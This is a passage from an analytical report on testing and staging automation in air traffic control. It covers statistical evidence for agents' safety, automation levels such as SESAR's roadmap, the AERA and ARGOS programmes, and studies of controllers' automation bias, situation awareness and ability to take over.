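Few losses of separation end in a collision, so a tester might try to show that the software meets the target by counting losses of separation instead of collisions. If one loss in 10,000 led to a collision, the EUROCONTROL limit would permit a loss every 645 hours, and less than three months without a loss in one sector would be enough to show that the software met the limit. But this argument depends almost entirely on the invented figure of one in 10,000. Nobody could measure the real figure for a new agent without letting it lose separation thousands of times. At the permitted rate, ten sectors together would also lose separation about every three days, which a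 service provider would hardly accept.

Counting events that happen often is more useful. If Hawk's six failures to ensure separation all occurred in one 90-minute examination, the rate was four an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.7. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the agent is not ready. A developer could tell within a few dozen hours of testing whether a new version had halved the rate. This is another reason for instructors to look for unsafe plans instead of waiting for losses of separation.

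### What simulation, proofs and safety nets can add

Simulation can supply the hours of testing. Bluebird's digital twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one computer could simulate 300,000 hours in 250 days, and a hundred computers could do it in two and a half days. The agent would have to run equally fast, with a new radar position arriving every eighth of a second, but at least one of Bluebird's agents had trouble keeping up at normal speed.

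The resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. If an agent mishandles an emergency that the simulator never produces, testers won't discover it even after a million simulated hours without a failure. Pepper and colleagues say testers still have to manually set up events such as radio failures, airspace incursions and cabin decompressions.

Staging such events is also far more efficient than waiting for them. Suppose a radio failure occurs once in 1,000 hours. If an agent handles 300 varied radio failures in the simulator without losing separation, then by the rule of three, its chance of losing separation during each failure is less than 1%. Radio failures would then cause fewer than one loss of separation in 100,000 hours, and the test would take 150 hours if each run lasted 30 minutes. The method works only for emergencies that somebody has thought of and whose frequency the tester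 knows.

Kent and colleagues have built simulation into their agent, Mallard. Every few seconds, it simulates up to an hour ahead for all the aircraft in its sector, varying the wind and how quickly pilots respond. It also simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives another instruction, which is close to the definition of ensured separation that Hawk and Falcon failed to meet. If Mallard predicts a conflict, it tries solutions from a ranked list and simulates the whole sector again after each one. If it finds no safe plan, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller, which its developers count as a failure. Controllers who reviewed Mallard's logic found it familiar and sound. So far, Mallard has attempted only a few of the simpler exercises and has yet to take the full examination.

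Mallard checks only a sample of what could happen, so it can miss a dangerous case. In the right-angled crossing from the first section, slowing B to 440 knots gave a closest approach of 6.7 NM, but B would break the minimum if it flew at 450 knots. If B's speed varies around the planned value with a standard deviation of 5 knots, B will break the minimum about 2.4% of the time, and a set of 20 random simulations will miss the problem about three times in five.

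A formal check covers every case within stated limits. In this example, the closest approach shrinks steadily as B's speed rises towards 480 knots, the speed at which both aircraft would reach the crossing point together. A program that tests the highest permitted speed has therefore covered all the lower ones too. If the limits are 10 knots either side of the plan, the program will reject a reduction to 440 knots and accept one to 430, which keeps the aircraft at least 6.7 NM apart. The proof holds only within those limits, so it doesn't cover a pilot who mishears the instruction. It also doesn't show whether slowing B was a sensible choice. Formal checks are most useful for constraints that an agent must never relax for efficiency.

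Independent safety nets reduce how much testing each part of the system needs. If an agent runs for 3,000 hours without help and never loses separation, the test shows that it loses separation less than once in 1,000 hours. If a separate safety net also catches all of 300 staged conflicts, the agent and the net together should fail less than about once in 100,000 hours. Testing them separately takes a small fraction of the 300,000 hours that a direct test would need.

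Multiplying the two failure rates works only if the agent and the conflict alert fail for different reasons. If they use the same radar data, both can be wrong about where an aircraft is. If one in ten of the agent's failures came from bad data that also made the alert fail, the bound on their combined failure rate would rise to about one in 9,000 hours. The existing short-term conflict alert also needs a controller who is ready to act on it. The collision-avoidance system in the cockpit is more independent because it measures the distance to other aircraft itself. However, ICAO's rules do not allow states to take that system into account when they decide whether an area needs air traffic services, so it would be a weak reason to accept a less reliable agent.

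## Choosing the stages of automation

No practical test can show directly that an agent meets the official accident targets. A service provider that wants to use an agent therefore has to restrict what the agent may do at first and relax the restrictions as evidence accumulates. The provider can let the agent do part of the controller's job for every aircraft, the whole job for some aircraft, or the whole job in some airspace or at some hours. These arrangements differ in how much work they take off the controller and in how they can fail.

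### Scales of automation

Most discussions of staged automation go back to a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published in 1978 for people operating undersea robots. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens printed in 2000, its ten levels are roughly these:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
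3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

At level 6, a bad clearance goes to the pilot if the controller overlooks it, whereas at level 5 an overlooked suggestion is never sent, and aircraft that already have ensured separation stay apart without it. If the level 6 software allowed 15 seconds for a veto, a controller who looks at each aircraft once a minute would see only about a quarter of the clearances in time, unless an alert pointed them out. Responding to these alerts would interrupt the controller's other work for every clearance, which is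 nearly as much trouble as approving each one.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that each of a system's four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) can have its own level of automation, so one number cannot describe the whole system. Today's control centres have automated much of the first two functions but little of the deciding. For air traffic control, the three researchers recommended high levels of automation in gathering and analysing information, if the system proves reliable. Except in low-risk situations, they would let software suggest a decision but not carry it out.

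SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, part of the official European ATM Master Plan, sets dates for its levels of automation. It defines four levels above level 0 by the controller's remaining role.

| Level | Controller's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Software shows all the feasible options, and the controller makes every decision |
| 2 | Director | Software works out the best solution, and the controller improves it where necessary and has the final say |
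| 3 | Supervisor | The controller chooses which aircraft or tasks the software handles, and can override it |
| 4 | Safeguarder | Software works by itself under supervision, and suggests going back to level 3 or lower when it nears the limits of its design |

Under the roadmap, Europe would still be at level 0 in 2030, although machine learning would gradually enter flow management, control and airport work. Europe would reach level 2 by 2035, with the help of speech recognition, better path prediction and tools that direct the controller's attention. Some phases of flight would run at level 4 by 2045, but the roadmap gives no date for level 3. Its levels are matched to EASA's AI levels where AI is used for automation, but simple tasks would reach high levels without AI.

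The four levels divide the work between controllers and software in different ways. At levels 1 and 2, the software does part of the work on every aircraft. At level 3 it takes over chosen aircraft, and at level 4 it takes over whole phases of flight. Because a controller evaluates every solution at level 2 but not at level 3, a good record at level 2 is weak evidence that the software will work well at level 3.

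SESAR JU also expects controllers to cover larger areas and to qualify based on their ability to operate the system instead of their knowledge of particular sectors. Licensing rules would change to allow this, and machines would exchange most routine messages without voice. But level 4 relies on returning to lower levels of automation when traffic becomes too difficult, which is when controllers most need to know the local airspace. SESAR JU promises training schemes that preserve the appropriate skills, but doesn't explain how a controller could know a much larger area equally well.

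The new platforms that level 4 requires are still at the design stage. In July 2026, sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026) described HAVEN, a SESAR project to deliver a blueprint for the future control platform. The roadmap's target for 2030 is only significant progress on such platforms.

### Dividing the work by function

If the stages are divided by function, the software first suggests solutions, later carries them out unless the controller objects, and finally acts without consulting the controller. The Maastricht centre has reached the first of these stages. TU Delft, whose researchers did the underlying work, reports that the centre introduced LORD, a tool that helps controllers choose a solution, in March 2024. The controllers' previous software only identified possible conflicts.

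Having the controller check the software's suggestions is cautious, but it limits how much work the software can save. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) point out that checking a suggested solution may take a controller as long as finding one, or longer. They compare the software to a trainee who needs an experienced controller alongside. Checking is quickest when the software solves the conflict as the controller would have, so conformance matters most in tools that only suggest. Software that acts by itself saves more time, but it leaves the controller to watch for rare errors, which people do badly.

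The FAA planned to go through all these steps more than forty years ago in its Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA) programme. *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages* (Lipps and Swedish, 1983) describes the programme's six packages in detail.

| Package | What the software would do | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Predict paths and warn of conflicts with other aircraft, terrain and restricted airspace | Decide and act |
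| 1.02 | Look further ahead, check for moving storms and remind the controller of planned instructions | Decide and act |
| 2.01 | Name a general manoeuvre for each conflict | Fill in the details |
| 2.02 | Offer several complete solutions and send the chosen one by data link | Choose and approve |
| 2.03 | Offer one solution and send the resulting clearance automatically | Approve the solution, then veto the clearance if necessary |
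| 3 | Plan and resolve routine traffic alone | Handle special situations |

Every package depended on accurate path predictions, which required controllers to enter each new clearance into the computer. Lipps and Swedish acknowledged that the last package "may never be completely achieved". They justified automating in stages by arguing that the FAA would put safety, training and acceptance at risk if it automated too quickly.

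AERA needed a new computer platform, the Advanced Automation System. *Key Aspects of FAA's Plans* (1985), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported that the FAA intended to write AERA's specifications into the platform's contract before running some of its planned simulation tests, and that its plans for validating those specifications were uncertain. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* reported in 1992 that the platform's estimated cost had doubled and its schedule had slipped by six years, because the FAA had underestimated the effort.

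Congress cancelled the platform in 1994 despite a favourable cost-benefit analysis, according to *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024). Nelson worked on both programmes at MITRE, the research organisation that developed AERA. By then the FAA had replaced its old mainframes, but only with newer machines that did the same job. AERA's most lasting product was URET, a MITRE tool that predicts conflicts and lets controllers test a change of route, which is roughly what the first package promised. In 1998, the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* still described resolving conflicts as largely the controller's task.

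Nelson says the people involved never agreed on what went wrong. Many colleagues blamed an attempt to change too much at once, but he disagrees. *Back To The Future*, from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, presents AERA 3 as an attempt to replace controllers after their 1981 strike, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. In the FAA's 1983 description, however, controllers handle the unusual cases. Whatever the motive, the programme ended before controllers could use the veto stage or full automation on real traffic, so its failure is evidence about how to buy large computer systems but only weak evidence about whether software can control aircraft.

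### Dividing the work by aircraft

The software can instead take complete charge of some flights while the controller handles the rest. Neither has to approve the other's decisions, which can save the controller time. The difficulty is a mixed conflict, in which an aircraft under the controller conflicts with one under the software. If both respond, each may keep reacting to the other's instructions, but if the rules make the controller responsible for resolving it, the controller has to understand traffic that the software has been handling.

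De Rooij and colleagues tested this division with six Maastricht controllers in a simulator. Each controlled two merged sectors, through which 104 flights passed in 95 minutes. The software kept its aircraft apart by changing their flight levels, but could not turn them or send them on shortcuts. The controllers had to resolve every mixed conflict, and could hand a flight to the software or take it back at any time.

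The controllers handled flights for 23% of the total flight time but issued 51% of the clearances. The software could not give shortcuts, so they often took over a flight briefly to give it one. Their workload ratings showed no significant correlation with the share of flights that the software handled. Traffic was light and there was no radio work, so a busier test might show a clearer benefit.

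One mixed conflict developed far enough to set off the short-term conflict alert. The controller had not noticed it because the other aircraft came out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (the software's flights were shown in blue). All six controllers said they paid less attention to those flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them.

The researchers had suggested to each controller how to allocate flights, based either on how far a flight had to climb or descend or on its sector. Most controllers ignored the suggestion. They cared more about the traffic around a flight, and were reluctant to delegate one aircraft among several they were handling themselves. An allocation rule therefore has to account for interactions between flights. The trial had only six participants and included no wind or pilot delay, so it provides little evidence about safety, but the gap between flight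 time and clearances illustrates a general problem.

Consider an invented sector with 40 flights an hour. The software takes the 24 that meet no other traffic, leaving the controller 16 that all interact with at least one other. Suppose that every flight needs half a minute of routine work, such as coordination and radio calls, and that the 16 produce 12 interactions, each of which takes two minutes to solve. Before the software arrives, the controller's work in each hour is

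40 × 0.5 + 12 × 2 = 44 minutes

Removing 24 flights saves the controller only the routine work on those flights. If the controller also spends ten seconds checking on each flight the software handles, the saving is smaller.

| Arrangement | Routine work | Solving interactions | Checking the software | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller handles all 40 | 20 min | 24 min | 0 | 44 min | |
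| Software takes 24, unchecked | 8 min | 24 min | 0 | 32 min | 27% |
| Software takes 24, with checks | 8 min | 24 min | 4 min | 36 min | 18% |

The controller has 60% fewer flights but at most 27% less work. Even 27% may be too high, because the 24 flights handled by the software meet no other traffic only as long as the other 16 keep to their expected paths. When the controller turns one of the 16, it may cross the path of one of the 24.

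A service provider that mistook the 60% for spare capacity could overload the controller, because the number of interactions grows roughly with the square of the traffic. At 60 flights an hour, about 27 interactions would take 54 minutes to solve, and the routine work on at least 24 interacting flights would add another 12, giving the controller 66 minutes of work every hour. To keep the load at the original 44 minutes, the provider could raise traffic by only about 20%, or 13% if the controller has to check on the software.

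### ARGOS at Maastricht

ARGOS is the main attempt to put a division by aircraft into practice. EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) explains why the Maastricht centre chose it. A 2017 study cast doubt on the belief that a centre could reach full automation by automating one task after another, because each step brought new difficulties. The centre's planners called that route Path A and expected it to lead through a stage in which software makes most decisions and operators merely monitor a system that engineers designed without enough regard for them. On Path B, software gets full control in a narrow environment, which the centre then gradually widens.

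The centre chose Path B, but the strategy still divides work by function where traffic is difficult. It aims to fully automate separation for basic flights and to support the controller's decisions on complex ones. It also aims to fully automate flow management, which is the planning done before flights reach the tactical stage.

A basic flight is one that needs little attention, such as an airliner crossing high above the sector's other traffic. Flights that need several level changes, or may interact with several others, stay with the controller. In 2019 the centre was training a machine-learning model to recognise basic flights and the factors that make them basic. EUROCONTROL put the share of Maastricht's traffic that climbs or descends at 80%, so if ARGOS handled only level flights, it would leave most of the traffic to controllers.

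ARGOS tries to send each flight directly to its exit point. If the path is free of conflicts, it lets a departing aircraft climb to its agreed exit level as soon as possible and keeps an arriving one high for as long as possible. It must also keep aircraft inside the sector and in sequence at the exit. The early prototype required a predicted separation of 6.5 NM eight minutes ahead. The engineers later raised this to 8 NM, which rules out more solutions.

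ARGOS is also designed to check whether each aircraft has received the right instruction. After sending a climb clearance by data link, it compares the cleared level with the level the crew has selected in the cockpit. This can catch a wrongly entered level before the aircraft reaches it. For a change of route, Hendrickx describes comparing the cleared route with the path that the aircraft's computer reports.

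The system uses rules to choose clearances and relies less on machine learning. Hendrickx lists pre-trained models that predict an aircraft's speed and rate of climb from data such as its type, its operator and the temperature. An error in these predictions can still be dangerous, but engineers can measure it by comparing predictions with radar records, then allow a margin for it. Setting such a margin is much harder when machine learning is used to choose the clearance.

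The legal position also favours rules. De Rooij and colleagues wrote in 2024 that operators could not yet use AI in tactical control, and the centre intends to certify ARGOS under the existing process. Rules also make it easier to show controllers what the 2019 prototype had to show them, such as why an aircraft has not started climbing and what rate of climb the solution assumes. ARGOS's heuristics are probably an advantage for flights that mostly need a direct route and an early climb, although Carvell and colleagues contrast them with the latest AI techniques as if heuristics were a limitation.

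ARGOS remains a prototype, although Carvell and colleagues called it the closest any system had come to automating controllers' decisions. According to EUROCONTROL, the centre's director spoke in January 2026 only of a "drive to explore new technologies, including automation". As of early December, no operational use appears to have been announced.

### Dividing the work by airspace or hour

ARGOS began as an idea for controlling traffic between one and three in the morning, and EUROCONTROL still gives night traffic as an example of when ARGOS might act alone. If software controls every aircraft in a sector, conflicts between those aircraft and ones under human control can occur only near the sector's boundary. It is also always clear whether the controller or the software is in charge. Developers of driverless vehicles have similarly started with dedicated lanes or mapped parts of a city.

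Human controllers would still run the neighbouring sectors, and the software would have to negotiate with them. If a storm made an agreed exit level unusable, for example, the software would have to propose another or answer a phone call about it. Bluebird's examination does not test negotiation, so passing it would not show that an agent could run a sector alone.

Automating quiet hours also gives controllers the least relief, because they need help when traffic is heavy. Handing over the night shift saves staff only if nobody has to stay ready to take control. A provider that keeps a controller on standby gains experience with the software but saves few working hours. That experience also accumulates slowly, since two hours a night in one sector add up to 730 hours a year, about the same as a month of round-the-clock testing. Night traffic produces few conflicts, so the results would not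 apply to the daytime.

Controllers may object as well. Three of the six controllers in the Maastricht trial rejected allocation by sector because they thought the decision should depend on the situation. Two saw some use for it when one sector was much busier than the other.

A provider can combine the divisions. It could let software suggest solutions to difficult conflicts by day and control basic flights at night, and later let it control basic flights by day too. Each permission would rest on evidence from similar traffic, and a problem with one would not force the provider to withdraw the others.

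### When to move forward and when to move back

Target dates like those in the SESAR roadmap help a provider plan its budget, but they are not evidence that the next stage is safe. To judge that, the provider needs measurable conditions. It should set them before a stage begins, or it may be tempted to relax them when a deadline approaches. The figures in this table are illustrative, and a provider would have to adapt them to its own traffic and agree on them with its regulator.

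| Measure | Move forward if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans, as judged by instructors who do not know whether a person or the software made them | They find none in 3,000 consecutive solutions | They confirm one, until engineers have found and fixed the cause |
| Aircraft outside the range of paths that the software predicted with 99% confidence | About 1 in 100, in all the traffic the next stage will include | 4 or more in any 100 |
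| Controller's total work, including checking the software | It falls at the same level of traffic | It rises above that of the previous stage |
| Taking over without the software | Controllers ensure separation in every drill at the highest permitted traffic | A drill fails, or too few qualified controllers are on shift |
| Data and weather | Tests have covered the conditions of the next stage | Data arrive late, or conditions leave the tested range |

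If the software produced 3,000 solutions and none was unsafe, the rule of three would put the rate of unsafe solutions below about one in 1,000. This would take 250 hours in the invented sector, which has 12 interactions an hour. As in a shadow trial, the count restarts when the software changes. If the provider has to move from approval to veto, it should also insert bad clearances in a simulator and count how many the controllers stop, because a high acceptance rate at the approval stage may only mean that controllers have stopped checking.

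The provider can detect a fault earlier by tracking path errors than by waiting for an unsafe plan. If the predictions are still accurate and the errors are independent, about 2% of batches of 100 flights will have 4 or more errors by chance. At 40 flights an hour around the clock, that is a false alarm about every six days. If the true error rate rises to 5%, the provider will detect the rise from a single batch about three times in four. Waiting for two bad batches in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every ten months, but the provider would take longer to notice a real fault.

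At SESAR's level 4, the software suggests returning to an earlier stage of automation when it nears its limits. This works for limits the software can measure, such as late data, but the software may not detect errors in its prediction model. A separate monitor should therefore compare predictions with radar data, and the controller should be able to return to the earlier stage without giving a reason.

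How quickly to move back to an earlier stage depends on the problem. If a storm is approaching, the software can stop accepting flights and keep those it already has. With 24 flights an hour that each spend 15 minutes in the sector, it would be controlling about six aircraft, and the last would leave within 15 minutes. If the software itself is unreliable, the controller has to take over all six at once. Flow managers can reduce the traffic, but aircraft already in the air will keep arriving. A provider should therefore show that controllers can handle the first 15 minutes after such a takeover before it raises traffic above what they can manage without the software.

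## Keeping the controller able to take over

Almost every stage between advice and full automation depends on a controller being able to supervise the software and step in when it fails. The controller may have to veto a bad clearance, override a poor solution or take back control of six aircraft at once. Experiments on whether controllers can do this mostly test conflict detection, because researchers can easily score whether someone found a conflict and how quickly.

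Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that pointed out conflicts in simulated traffic. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. In a second experiment the tool was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict when they worked without it. Having the tool evidently made them less likely to find that conflict themselves.

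Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also found that controllers with a reliable tool detected conflicts sooner and more often than they did by hand, but that their performance fell significantly when the tool was imperfect. Tools that missed conflicts seemed to do slightly more harm than tools that raised false alarms, though the difference was marginal.

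### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software instead of checking for oneself. A controller may follow bad advice from the software, or overlook a conflict because it was not flagged. The results of two recent Australian experiments on overlooked conflicts differ on which kind of automation is riskier.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) trained 204 students to control simulated traffic for three half-hour runs. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same level, and the student decided whether they would conflict and what to do. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by making one aircraft climb. The software failed on 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups. Students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds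 longer to deal with the ones it missed, but both groups caught about the same share of those.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people with similar software that failed only once. The table compares three of the study's groups with a fourth, whose software resolved conflicts without highlighting them.

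| What the software did | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |
| Highlighted and resolved | Resolving only | 8 points lower, and detection was 23.6 seconds faster |
| Highlighted and resolved | Both | 15 points higher |

People apparently used the highlighting to decide where to look. It helped while it worked, but those who had only highlighting did worst when it failed. A service provider therefore can't assume a tool is safe just because it leaves every decision to the controller.

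The number of failures may explain why the two experiments disagree. Griffiths and colleagues' software failed about every 15 minutes, so the students had good reason to keep looking for conflicts. Software fit for real traffic would fail far less often, so the experiment with a single failure is the more realistic test. Professional controllers might still do better than either group of novices.

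Tools can divert controllers' attention even when they work properly. *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) investigates losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that occurred although the conflict detection tool had worked as designed. It suggests that time spent examining the possible conflicts the tool flags leaves controllers less time to scan for others.

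In the SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warns that repeated use of advisory tools may lead to automation bias, especially when workload is high. It wants further work on formal ways to monitor how people use such tools.

### Losing the picture

Controllers call their understanding of the traffic "the picture", and psychologists call it situation awareness. It includes noticing what is there, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A controller who gives the instructions builds much of the picture while doing so, but one who only watches has to build it deliberately.

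*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), a study for the FAA, compared controlling traffic with only monitoring it. Sixteen controllers from 12 American centres each worked four half-hour scenarios. They controlled the traffic in two, and in the other two they watched aircraft that stayed apart without their help. An experimenter phoned them with questions, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and timed their answers.

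In light traffic, the controllers answered questions equally fast whether they were controlling or only watching. But when a new aircraft arrived every minute, they took twice as long to answer questions about the present traffic if they were only watching. Watching had no such effect on their answers about future traffic. Controllers who had been watching also placed fewer aircraft labels correctly on a map afterwards. They rated their own awareness as highly as when they had been in control, so a supervisor can't find out whether controllers are ready to take over just by asking them.

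Mercer, Gabets and colleagues at NASA tested a more extreme separation of roles in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*. They hid all the traffic from eight retired controllers until software detected a conflict, then showed every aircraft and highlighted the two in conflict. In hour-long runs, the controllers issued a solution after 45 seconds on average, compared with 68 seconds when they had to detect the conflicts themselves. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the blank display slowed them down. With the blank display, they answered questions about the traffic about a second more slowly and roughly as accurately.

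These controllers knew when they had to act and which aircraft to look at, but a controller supervising an agent that has failed silently knows neither. Together, the two experiments suggest that losing the picture is most harmful when nothing alerts the controller to the problem.

### Too little work, then too much

Supervising automation usually reduces a controller's workload. In the NASA study, controllers rated their workload at 1.9 out of 6 when software detected the conflicts and 2.8 when they did it themselves. Light work can make people less attentive. A provider may also use the spare time to accept more traffic, and if the automation then fails, the controller has more work than before it was introduced.

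In the previous section's invented sector, the provider could raise traffic by 13% with the software running and still keep the controller's work at the original 44 minutes an hour. If the software then failed, the controller would have about 53 minutes of work an hour and would also have to find out what the software had been doing.

Griffiths and colleagues found that overload was the clearer danger. Students in the study rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When a student's rating rose one point above their average, the odds of catching the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally catches 80% of missed conflicts would then catch about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.4.

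*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) found no such damage among 17 professional controllers. The controllers worked for eight minutes with many automated aids, eight with today's tools and eight with aids that malfunctioned. In the last phase, the software sometimes marked a conflict as being handled when it was not. Traffic was dense, with up to three conflicts at once, but the controllers' performance did not differ significantly between the phases.

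This is weak evidence that controllers cope well with failures. Controllers' attention has little time to drift in eight minutes, and with 17 people the researchers could reliably detect only large differences. Their performance score is also a poor measure of how well controllers take over. They divided an expert's rating by the controller's own rating, then gave higher scores to controllers who answered a pop-up question faster. Controllers could therefore raise their scores by rating themselves lower. The expert's ratings alone showed no significant difference either, but they covered each phase as a whole rather than the response to each malfunction.

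### Skills that fade

No published experiment appears to have followed controllers through months of automation to measure what they forget. The closest evidence comes from pilots. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures.

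Controllers would risk the same kind of loss, because their work is mostly such thinking and involves little manual skill. They might still know how to phrase a clearance long after they had lost the habit of spotting a conflict ten minutes ahead.

Skills may also fade quickly. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

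### A time budget for a head-on conflict

Suppose that software wrongly clears an aircraft to the level of another coming the other way. They are 40 nautical miles apart and each is flying at 480 knots, so they are closing at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute. They will be 5 miles apart in

(40 − 5) / 960 × 3,600 = 131 seconds

and will meet 19 seconds later. To keep them separated, the controller has to get one of them 1,000 feet above or below the other within those 131 seconds.

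| Step | Favourable | Middling | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s |
| Rebuild the picture, choose a solution and issue it | 30 s | 45 s | 70 s |
| Finish the call and hear the readback | 8 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Crew reacts and the aircraft changes level by 1,000 feet | 35 s | 50 s | 75 s |
| Total | 83 s | 135 s | 225 s |
| Compared with 131 seconds | 48 s to spare | 4 s late | 94 s late |

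A controller who looks at each aircraft once a minute will take half a minute on average to reach the right one, and may not see the problem at first glance. The second row is based on the study by Mercer and colleagues, in which controllers issued about half of their solutions within 30 seconds and took 43 to 70 seconds on average, depending on the conditions. They might have been quicker in an emergency, but they also had software that showed them the conflict. The last two rows are assumptions that allow for a call the controller has to repeat, a crew that takes 5 to 15 seconds to react, and a climb or descent of 1,000 to 2,000 feet a minute.

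In the middle case, the aircraft are about 900 feet apart vertically when they come within 5 miles of each other horizontally. This is a loss of separation but not a near collision. In the unfavourable case, the crew starts to change level 15 seconds after the predicted time at which the two aircraft would meet.

An alert would help, but not always enough. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes the FAA's Conflict Alert, which predicts losses of separation two to three minutes ahead. If it went off two minutes ahead, the controller might notice the problem after 15 seconds instead of 60. The unfavourable case would still take 49 seconds too long, and the aircraft would pass about 500 feet apart. The collision-avoidance system in the cockpit would probably have intervened by then.

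To survive the unfavourable case without an alert, the aircraft would have to be 65 miles apart when the problem began. That distance assumes a single conflict. If the software failed with three conflicts pending, and the controller needed 55 seconds to solve each one and instruct the crew, the third crew would get its instruction after 195 seconds.

### Remedies and their evidence

Showing controllers more information doesn't necessarily prepare them to take over. MAHALO's fuller displays had no overall effect on how controllers responded to suggestions. Bowden and colleagues offer better evidence for a second, independent source of information, in their case highlighting. If the 23.6 seconds it saved carried over to the middle case, the controller would finish with almost 20 seconds to spare. But the highlighting would have to use different data or methods from the software it checks, because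 people did worse when both failed.

Software that shows its plan could let a controller see which instruction is due next and notice if the software doesn't issue it. However, the plans can be hard to read, as Falcon's were, and no experiment appears to have measured whether seeing them makes takeovers faster.

Some evidence suggests that regular periods of manual control may help people notice when automation fails. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people supervise an automated system in a flight simulation. Those who took manual control for ten minutes in the middle of the session detected more failures afterwards. The experiment did not involve air traffic controllers, but a provider could easily test the idea by giving each controller some traffic to handle by hand during every shift.

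Other researchers want software to decide when to hand work back to the controller. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates vigilance from brain activity and eye movements and uses the estimate to adjust the level of automation. Its developers tested it with 14 professionals. A fixed schedule avoids two problems with this approach. First, it is hard to know which signal the software should act on. In an earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues, students reacted more slowly to failures when their trust in the software rose, but in the 2025 study, rising trust went with catching more failures. Second, handing work back to a tired controller could make matters worse, since both fatigue and workload reduced the number of failures that students caught.

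Refresher training should expose controllers to software failures. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always completely. No comparable test with controllers seems to exist, and nobody has established how often they would need such training.

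Earlier alerts give controllers more time but produce more false alarms, because predictions become less certain further ahead. The FAA's Conflict Probe predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, and Rein and colleagues report that controllers generally think it raises too many false alarms. Rein and colleagues also estimated from 12 earlier studies that an aid has to be right at least 65% of the time to improve performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

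Whether a tool passes that threshold can depend on whether the pairs it correctly ignores are counted. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, 10 of which will conflict, and flags nine of those 10 along with 20 pairs that won't. It classifies nearly 98% of the pairs correctly, but only 9 of its 29 alerts are real. If the 970 pairs it correctly ignored are left out, it is right only 30% of the time. The FAA's Conflict Probe likewise exceeded the threshold when Rein and colleagues counted every correct non-alert, and fell short when they counted none. A provider should therefore judge an alerting tool by the share of its alerts that are real as well as the share of conflicts it catches.

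Fail-safe clearances make a fast takeover unnecessary. With ensured separation, the two aircraft in the head-on example would have passed safely even if the controller had noticed nothing for five minutes. No experiment has yet shown how much this helps controllers who take over a whole sector. But it is the only one of these remedies that does not depend on anyone noticing the failure in time, so ensured separation is even more important when software issues the clearances than when a controller does.

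### Whether a person should be the safeguard

Some people regard the controller as the main safeguard because equipment fails. A 1997 National Academies volume states that some unreliability is inevitable however well engineers design and test a system, and that controllers' skills already make up for ageing equipment. A controller can also respond to events no developer foresaw, and is unlikely to make the same mistake as the software at the same moment.

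Supervising automation can make failures easier to detect than controlling by hand. A review by MITRE describes a 1977 experiment in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility. They took longer to notice a failure affecting an axis of movement, such as pitch, when they were controlling that axis by hand, and they missed failures entirely only in that situation. Flying by hand presumably left them less attention for checking.

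Opponents reply that supervision is the task people do worst. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators to handle the hardest situations while depriving them of the practice they need. On this view, software should either assist a controller who stays in charge or be fully able to manage its own failures.

*Humanwashing* (2026) adds that saying a human is "in the loop" reveals little about who controls or oversees what. It distinguishes a control loop, through which a person can act, from an information loop, through which the person knows what is happening. A controller with an override button is in the control loop but could still know too little about the traffic to use the button well.

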